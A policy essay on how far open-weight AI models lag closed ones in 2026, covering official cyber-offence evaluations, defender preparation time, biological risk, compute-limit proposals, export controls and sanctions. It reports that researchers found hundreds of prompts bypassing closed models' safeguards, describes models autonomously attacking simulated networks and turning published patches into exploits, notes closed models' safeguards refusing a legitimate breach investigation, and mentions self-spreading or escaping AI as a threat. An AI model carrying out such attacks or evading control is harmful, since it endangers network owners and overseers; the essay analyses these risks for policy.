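Closed models aren't secure either. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of prompts that could bypass the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that by late 2025 it had found weaknesses in every system it tested, although its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. So a closed model's safeguards mostly make misuse slower and harder, and give the developer a chance to notice and respond.

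### Official tests of cyber ability

In July 2026 AISI published its first public comparison of open and closed models' cyber abilities. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 need only a technical background, and the hardest 8 need more than ten years of security experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's unpublished tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months.

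AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The planned attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a leading model for cyber tasks. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked security skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

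The open models were also cheaper to run. The table uses the developers' list prices. A full run means 100 million tokens on a simulated network, and the short tasks are those that both models solved every time.

| Models compared | Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | Full run | $85 | $46 |
| Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | Full run | $85 | $1.19 |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | One short task | $15.17 | $6.12 |
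| Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | One short task | $12.50 | $0.28 |

V4-Pro got less far in the network than Opus 4.5, so its $1.19 cost is not directly comparable. The comparison is fairer on the short tasks, where V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper. This supports Scher's view that the cost of inference is not a major obstacle to misuse.

Later that month, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only closed models had done before. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, had been the first to do so, succeeding in six of ten attempts.

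With one success in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But a low rate matters less to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts might alert the people defending a real company's network, but the simulated network has no defenders, and its builders put the weaknesses there on purpose.

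The security company Irregular reached a similar view of K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable over long tasks than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. K3 made some progress on the company's hardest set of challenges but solved none of them.

A month later GLM-5.3 overtook K3. CAISI and Z.ai both use ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in browser software into working exploits.

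| Model | Weights | Released (2026) | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | June | 24% | AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | open | July | 32% | AISI and CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | April | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | open | August | 54% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | closed | April | 57% | CAISI |
| Fable 5 | closed | June | 78% | Z.ai |

GLM-5.3's score comes from its developer, Z.ai, but it looks believable because Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2, K3 and Opus 4.8 are within about three points of the official ones. If it is right, an open model more than doubled its predecessor's score in two months and almost matched a closed model whose abilities had alarmed governments in April. Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it added training, though Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that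 Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding flaws.

GLM-5.3 has caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, it scored 84.5%, slightly above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws, it solved 130 of 869 tasks in six hours, while Fable 5 solved 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them, so this pattern slightly favours defence for now.

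### Why estimates of the lag disagree

Other researchers have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability. Epoch AI compared the best of each on its capabilities index for every day from January to May 2026. It later made a similar index for cyber tasks alone, which it lists in *Open-weight models*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale.

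| Measure | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | best available, January–May | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
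| Raschka, general index | Amazon Ergo | almost 6 months |

Part of the disagreement is statistical. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. Moonshot's K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the margins of error overlap enough that K2.6 can count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

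The lag also depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which had come out 52 days before Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and 64 days before it released the weights. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Lags also differ widely between developers, which the average does not show. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was almost three times as far behind at release as K3.1 Pro.

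The measured gap between open and closed models probably depends most on the choice of test, since developers can tune models to public questions. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a well-known public test of graduate-level science, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. A comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found the same pattern, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

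Jack Clark of Anthropic saw a similar weakness in K3, describing it in *Import AI 465* as brittle in ways that suggested tuning to benchmarks. He thought that open models sometimes lack a little of the general ability of closed ones. Clark's employer sells closed models, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the private scores also support it. Very short estimates of the lag, such as Raschka's, are therefore best read as lower limits. Closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer still.

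For cyber defence, AISI's figures of 4 to 7 months are more useful than any general index, because they measure cyber ability and Epoch AI's separate estimate of 6 to 7 months falls within that range. AISI also withholds details of its most sensitive tasks, so developers have less opportunity to tune models to them.

A lag in months doesn't say how large the difference in ability is. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task the best models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If the task length doubles every d months, a model that is L months behind can manage tasks

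2^(−L/d)

times as long as the leader's. With d at 4.7, that is 55% for a four-month lag, 36% for seven months and 23% for ten. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend, so the same lag may now mean a wider gap in ability.

These lags also describe only past progress. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, before the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict how quickly open models would repeat those jumps. GLM-5.3 provided a partial answer in August, when it passed GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and almost matched Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI's broader cyber index implies a lag of six or seven months, which would put GLM-5.3 level with models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

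### What defenders did with the time

AISI calls the lag "preparation time". While only closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses before others can exploit those weaknesses without restriction. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She argues from the access effect that governments cannot keep a given ability from spreading for long, because its cost keeps falling, so they should spend the interval making society more resilient.

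Whether the interval is long enough depends on how quickly defenders work. The time they have to spare is

s = L − (a + f + r + u),

where L is the lag, a is the wait before defenders get access to the new model, f is the time to find a flaw, r the time to write and test a repair, and u the time until users install it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that access, finding and repair take a month each and installation takes two. With a seven-month lag, defenders finish two months early. With a four-month lag, they are a month late. A developer that gives defenders access before the public release reduces a, and can even make it negative if the lag is counted from the public release. Nothing a developer does helps an organisation that never installs the repair.

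Some companies used the time. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, scanned more than 130 of its products around May 2026 and found 75 real flaws, over seven times its usual monthly number. It had fixed them all by the time Yellow published *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*. Palo Alto's technology chief, Lee Klarich, estimated that organisations had three to five months before attackers gained similar abilities. GLM-5.3's weights came out between three and four months later, so his estimate was accurate, at least on ExploitBench.

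It is harder to tell how much the new models contributed to this kind of work. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos Preview's gain in exploiting flaws was real and large, about seven months ahead of the trend. Its gain in finding flaws was unclear, because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Spending far more on the search would uncover more flaws even with an older model.

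Repairs can also create a danger, because developers of open-source software often publish them some time before the updated program reaches users, and anyone can study them to learn what was wrong. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published repairs for Firefox into working exploits for six releases before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster does not help much if u stays the same, and it may even make things worse for a while by giving attackers more published repairs to study.

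According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream reported in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The report is evidence that people misuse freely available tools, but it does not show that the attack required the newest open-weight models.

Meanwhile, the best closed models kept improving. On 1 December AISI published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no planned route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models of the summer, failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

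The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but advised organisations to reconsider their risk assessments.

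GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If open-weight models followed it by four to seven months, they would have the same ability between March and June 2027, possibly sooner, since the older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded. This estimate only extrapolates from past lags. It suggests that organisations should plan in months, though many take years to replace their computer systems.

### Why biology may be different

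In cyber defence, a stronger model can help repair a flaw that a weaker model could exploit, and a company can then send the repair to millions of computers in a day. Biology has no equivalent. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and the first authorised vaccines from Western companies came that December, after an exceptionally fast effort. Those 11 months are longer than most lags in the table and do not include the time needed to make and deliver billions of doses.

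AISI found that by 2025 the best AI models outperformed people with PhDs on its open-ended biology questions, and gave advice on laboratory problems that was up to 90% better than human experts' advice. In one of its studies, non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a sensitive experiment, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8–7.9). How much this raises the success rate depends on how many people succeed without a model. If 20% could write such a plan with the internet alone, the result would imply that about 54% could with a model.

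Those findings cover models released up to October 2025. AISI put the open-weight lag in general ability at four to eight months, so open-weight models would have reached the same level by mid-2026 if that lag applies here. It may not, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber tests. But SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on its biology tasks too.

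Turning a written plan into a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and none of these becomes easier to get when models become cheaper. AISI also found in 2025 that models struggled to complete some biological design work from start to finish. These obstacles give society more protection than it has against cyberattacks, for which an attacker needs only a working program.

Defenders can use a few months of early access to repair software, but the most useful preparations against biological threats take years. These include screening orders for dangerous genetic material, monitoring for outbreaks and keeping vaccine factories ready, and they would have to begin before anyone knows which model will be dangerous. A six-month lag does little for a country that has not started. Releasing an open-weight model with strong biological abilities is therefore harder to justify than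 releasing one with equally strong cyber abilities, even if misuse is less likely.

Cyber defence can be slow too. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that a criminal group can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web. Large software companies can repair flaws quickly, but hospitals, small firms and local governments often can't.

### The case for open weights

Open weights have benefits that a closed service cannot easily provide. An organisation can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it for years without a supplier changing or withdrawing it. Researchers can examine the model's internals, and AISI says that some of its safety research needs this access.

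Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's models were involved in a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, American models' safeguards kept them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions of others. Papadatos thinks this is overstated.

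Security firms have a similar complaint about closed models. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that a security team can at least see from an open refusal that a model is unsuitable, but a hidden restriction can make the model miss things without the team noticing. Their company, Hacktron, tested eight models on finding 15 flaws in a small web application that its makers had already fixed, and the open models did somewhat worse than the best closed ones. Hacktron sells security testing, so it gains from cheaper models, but its difficulty is real because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or from an intruder.

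At the rates AISI measured, 10,000 short tasks would cost $2,800 with V4-Pro and $125,000 with Opus 4.5. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program could perhaps raise the smaller sum. Z.ai has offered to scan such projects for free, and says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

Supporters also worry about concentrated power. If only a few companies control the best models, they and their governments decide who may use them, as the temporary American restrictions on Fable and Mythos showed. Clark expects widely available models to bring a boom in new businesses and more "sovereign intelligence" for anyone able to run them. But Clark also points out that most ideas for AI safety depend on governments acting through a small number of companies, which they can't rely on when weights are open. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing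 the race* reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, which would lose a great deal of business in a world dominated by open-weight models, called such a world "a dystopian hellscape".

Most of these benefits do not require a model that excels at exploiting software or at virology. A hospital that wants to keep its records private and a start-up building an accounting tool need neither ability. Defensive security work is the exception, because it requires nearly the same abilities as an attack. A developer could therefore withhold a few specific abilities and keep most of the value of open weights.

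Two Chinese developers have tried something like this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them under a permissive licence. Two weeks is enough to repair some urgent flaws, but it adds little to a lag of several months. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release.

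Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training. According to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), the released model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the restriction. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the ability remained, probably because so much of it comes from programming skill. Leaving material out should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, since a user would have to teach the model the missing skills instead of just removing its refusals.

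Such restraint works only if other developers show it too. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for two months when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro too limited could use GLM-5.3 instead. Moonshot's precaution can still keep the most capable open model from giving attackers more cyber ability than they already have, until another company releases a better model without that precaution.

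## Compute limits and export controls when training gets cheaper

Moonshot limited K3.1 Pro's cyber ability, but other developers did not have to do the same. A government can set binding rules for every developer in its territory, and several governments together could cover nearly all developers, as long as they can tell who is training a dangerous model. Identifying those developers gets harder as training gets cheaper. Cheaper training could therefore leave governments less time to act, even if transformative AI arrives no sooner.

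Peter Barnett of MIRI examines this problem in *The Closing Window*. MIRI's leaders think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, and the institute campaigns for an international agreement to prevent it. In the paper, Barnett asks only that governments keep the option of stopping AI development in case they later decide they need it.

### A limit on training runs

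Under the plan Barnett considers, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and check that nobody used them for a banned run. They would also restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and let rival governments verify all this. People could keep using existing models, except any that were "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett includes in this category models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, help build something that could, or be turned into something that could.

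Compute is convenient to limit because chips are physical objects and only a few factories make the best ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check a known data centre. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The operator would log what each chip did, and inspectors would re-run a sample of the logged jobs on computers both sides trusted. If the log was accurate, inspectors could then show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a banned training run.

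Inspectors could also limit the data flowing in and out of a group of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips that answer questions only need to send out text. Suppose a group of 128 chips can send one megabyte a second to the outside, enough for roughly 200,000 words. An update to a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes and would take 2.3 days to send. A training method that needed this exchange only once every 500 steps would cut the average delay to under seven minutes a step, and cheating would start to look practical. Companies and smaller groups keep publishing such methods.

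Scher and Thiergart thought governments could verify many agreements fairly soon if they accepted intrusive inspections, though most of the technical tools needed years of development. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But missiles, unlike AI systems of a given capability, did not become several times cheaper to build every year.

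### How a fixed limit loses its grip

Suppose governments ban runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a catastrophically dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, somebody who can use C FLOP has to wait

t = ln(10²⁷/C) / ln r years

before they can train it. Each chip in DeepSeek's V3 run did useful work at a rate of about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP a year, so 100 hidden chips of that type could do 1.1 × 10²⁴. The table uses the threefold and sixtyfold rates that Barnett quotes, with tenfold in between.

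| Who could train the dangerous model | Threefold a year | Tenfold | Sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone allowed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | after 2.1 years | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Someone with 100 hidden chips and a year to run them | 6.2 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Someone with one chip and a year to run it | 10.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

Governments could fix the problem in the first row by lowering the limit each year, though this would ban more and more harmless work. The problem in the second row is harder to fix, because they would have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters. In the third row, limits on compute no longer work at all.

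The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic for a ban that comes early enough. The fastest measured rates are for catch-up progress, so they would apply if a company had already built the 10²⁷ FLOP model and sold access to it. If nobody had built it, nobody could copy it, and the limit would weaken at something closer to the slower rate of frontier progress. Whether the ban comes before or after the first dangerous model therefore matters a great deal, perhaps more than exactly where governments set the limit.

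Researchers would still find better methods under a ban, and AI that can do research could speed up this work using only the chips that governments still allowed. Barnett therefore thinks a pause of more than a few months would need limits on research, which might include tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. These limits are the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the hardest to verify, since a secret research programme needs much less space and electricity than a data centre. Barnett's main reason for optimism is that few people can currently advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if they disappeared into a secret project.

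### Losses that governments cannot undo

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and no one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch every cluster able to run it, however small.

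*The Closing Window* lists 15 ways to lose the option of restraint and calls five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in algorithms;
- a new type of AI, or heavy use of inference compute, that makes training limits ineffective;
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of a model that can survive and spread without human help.

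According to Barnett, losing track of existing chips and the spread of chip factories to more countries are only "difficult" to reverse. Barnett classes company lobbying, weak enforcement and governments' refusal to allow inspections as reversible.

The five worst losses all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy almost for free, while chips are expensive, wear out and become obsolete. This makes a strong case for treating cheaper training as a more permanent problem than smuggled hardware, since researchers will still know a method after a government has seized the chips.

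The paper is less helpful on when to act. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. The same reasoning would have applied in 2020, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to give up now. The proposed first steps are fairly modest: track chips, make companies report their models' abilities, develop monitoring tools and talk to China. But they still have drawbacks. Barnett would limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer those buyers to large cloud companies, which would make universities and start-ups more dependent on those companies.

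### Compute thresholds in existing law

Current laws use the size of a training run to decide which developers have extra duties or need an export licence, rather than to ban large runs.

| Rule | Compute threshold | What it triggers | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports | The European Commission can change the figure or add models below it |
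| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; the main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | The legislature can amend it, with yearly advice from a state agency from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the same revenue test | Similar duties | The legislature can amend it |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP, closed models only | A licence to export the weights | The government rescinded it in November 2026 |
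| China's draft export rules, October 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP, as one of three tests | A licence to transfer the technology abroad | Ministries can revise the list |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the fourth rule, which the American government never enforced.

R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, so it falls below every threshold in the table. Even K3.1 Pro probably falls below 10²⁶. It has 104 billion active weights, and at six operations per active weight per token, its training would reach 10²⁶ only after about 160 trillion tokens, 11 times as much text as V3 was trained on. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but probably not enough to reach 10²⁶. Training would reach the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens.

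These thresholds handle the performance effect better than the access effect. The leading companies keep increasing their training compute, so a fixed threshold continues to cover their best models. Followers reach the same abilities later with less compute and may never cross it. That may be acceptable for a law about transparency at the largest companies, but it is a serious flaw if the goal is to prevent a dangerous ability from spreading.

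Regulators who update a threshold face pressure in both directions. As training budgets grow, a growing number of ordinary models will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, and their developers will want the European Commission to raise the threshold. But better methods also make models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it. No single number can solve both problems, so the Commission's power to add individual models is probably more useful than its power to move the threshold.

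China's draft instead covers models that need at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, have at least 2 trillion weights, or rank among the world's top ten in certain assessments, according to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*. The size test already looks likely to miss some capable models, since Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion weights, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. The ranking test adjusts automatically as models improve, but it would stop covering a dangerous model once ten others did better, even though that model had become no safer.

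### Why Amodei wants tighter chip controls

Amodei used DeepSeek's success to argue for stricter American controls on chip exports to China. He expected companies to spend their savings on better models, so cheaper training would not reduce the value of having more chips. He thought building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

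He wrote that American companies would certainly have those chips by 2026–2027, and that the question was whether China would too. If China got them, both countries would have extremely powerful AI, and China might gain the upper hand by devoting more of it to military uses. If it did not, the United States and its allies would have at least a temporary lead, which they might make last because AI can help build better AI.

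The argument works for the race to the frontier, because a method that everyone adopts does not help a country with fewer chips catch up. But controls cannot keep a given ability out of reach for long. Suppose training a model with that ability takes a million chips today. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, it will take 10,000 chips in two years. Amodei argued that the controls could work because smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion. By the same reasoning, smugglers could hide 10,000 chips, which would cost $200 million at $20,000 each.

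Amodei wants hardware concentrated to keep democracies ahead, while Barnett wants it concentrated so that rivals can verify that everyone has stopped. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier by reducing the number of governments that must take part. But a country that believes the controls are meant to keep it permanently behind has little reason to admit inspectors.

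### Whether the Chinese models of 2026 show that controls failed

By mid-2026, after nearly four years of chip controls, Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the American frontier on official cyber tests. The controls had not kept China years behind, but this doesn't clearly show that they had no effect, because Chinese companies could still use a great many restricted chips.

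Much of that access was apparently legal. An American rule of October 2023 barred exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not expressly bar Chinese companies from renting time on chips in those countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Michael Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's latest GB300 chips and used computing power in Thailand, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*.

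The controls on direct sales had also loosened. In January 2026, the Federal Register (2026) published a rule under which American officials would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The models of 2026 therefore show what Chinese developers could do under leaky controls, but provide little evidence of what they could do under tight ones.

In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule that it said would stop companies from getting round the restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), separate sites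 count together if they share computing resources or work, and chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes.

The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 750 chips could do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, enough to train V3 in five months. That is far too little compute to train a leading 2026 model. But this limit, too, is fixed while training methods keep improving, so a Chinese company will be able to do more within it each year.

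Early reports suggest the rule matters. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, people familiar with Moonshot said that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing, and that capacity in China could not make up the difference. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

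A delay of that size is plausible. If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier lag formula, cutting a follower's compute by a factor k adds

ln k / ln 12 years

to its lag. Halving it adds about three months. Six months corresponds to a 3.5-fold cut, or the loss of about 70% of its compute, which could easily happen to a company that prefers to rent abroad.

Still, these are anonymous forecasts about a rule that took effect on 19 November, and some existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Chips are also only one cause of delay. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed American companies' improved defences against distillation for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which had been planned for November. Moonshot had reportedly begun distilling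 Google's and Meta's models instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which had become harder to copy.

The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS now says that renting out the chips in this way has been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies doing it. The agency had previously advised that selling computing power as a service was outside its export regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such sales. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that the agency may therefore be expanding its powers without Congress.

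Export controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expected the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but Chinese companies to become less vulnerable to restrictions over time. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge called 2027 a critical year for showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the United States will lose much of its leverage, and any future agreement will require monitoring a second supply chain. Barnett therefore wants controls on chip-making equipment, which keep factories concentrated in a few places as well as keeping chips scarce.

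### Sanctions and the argument over open models

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned a dispute about copying into one about open weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would investigate whether Chinese open-weight models involved stolen intellectual property. If so, it could impose financial sanctions or put the companies on the Entity List, which generally cuts them off from advanced American technology.

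In June, the US government had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list to avoid friction with Beijing, even though an interagency panel had approved adding them (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). In October, it did sanction five Chinese entities, but over the alleged theft of Google's trade secrets (Steptoe, *Sanctions Update*, 2026).

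Sanctions could delay or weaken a company's next model by depriving it of chips and money, but they would not remove the copies of K3's weights that people have already downloaded. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales, but it would not stop a criminal group from using those models.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others published a letter warning lawmakers against "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many people can examine an open model and fix its weaknesses. According to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*, they wanted the government to deal with theft through targeted legal measures. @IT (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed a day later, and that 235 companies had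 signed by that weekend.

Some signatories had commercial reasons to object. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft's chief executive had argued that open models would help customers control their costs. OpenAI also signed, even though cheap open models compete with its main product. The letter is persuasive about ordinary software, but less so about a model with dangerous biological abilities, because outsiders who found a weakness in its safeguards could not repair the copies already in circulation.

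China was also considering limits. Its Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over a month to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the paper that China would have to accept that some models will become dangerous. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that Beijing could already have stopped open releases but hadn't, presumably because officials didn't think the danger was great enough. Any new limits might apply only to future models.

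The draft rules of October were milder towards open models than those talks had suggested. They would not cover open-source technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The rules mainly target private transfers of weights, code and expertise to foreign companies. The Commerce Ministry cited the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, but the rules also protect Chinese companies' business, since foreigners could still pay to use their models online. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that China would also prohibit exports of some AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical systems. This ban could reach further, but it is unclear how officials would apply it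 to a general model such as GLM-5.3, which is good at exploiting software but was not designed only for that.

China was expected to adopt the rules by the end of 2026. Both governments would then be able to slow the spread of advanced AI, but each has designed its rules mainly against the other. Neither set of rules provides for the mutual inspections that Barnett's plan depends on.

### Resilience instead of restriction

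Some critics think governments should spend less effort on controlling AI and more on withstanding its misuse. After K3's release, Semafor's technology editor argued that nobody can "stop software at the border" and that countries should strengthen their own defences, according to the site's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Helen Toner similarly argues for preparing during an "adaptation buffer".

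Falling costs strengthen this view because they weaken every fixed limit on compute, while a software flaw, once fixed, stays fixed however cheap attackers' models become. Defences also work against dangers that a compute threshold misses, such as a small distilled model or a modest one run for a very long time, and they do not require governments to inspect data centres or question researchers.

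Barnett's strongest reply concerns harms that society could not absorb, such as an engineered virus or an AI system that escapes human control. People who think those dangers are remote will reasonably find a global monitoring regime too burdensome, while people who think they are likely within a few years will not want to rely on defences that nobody has built.

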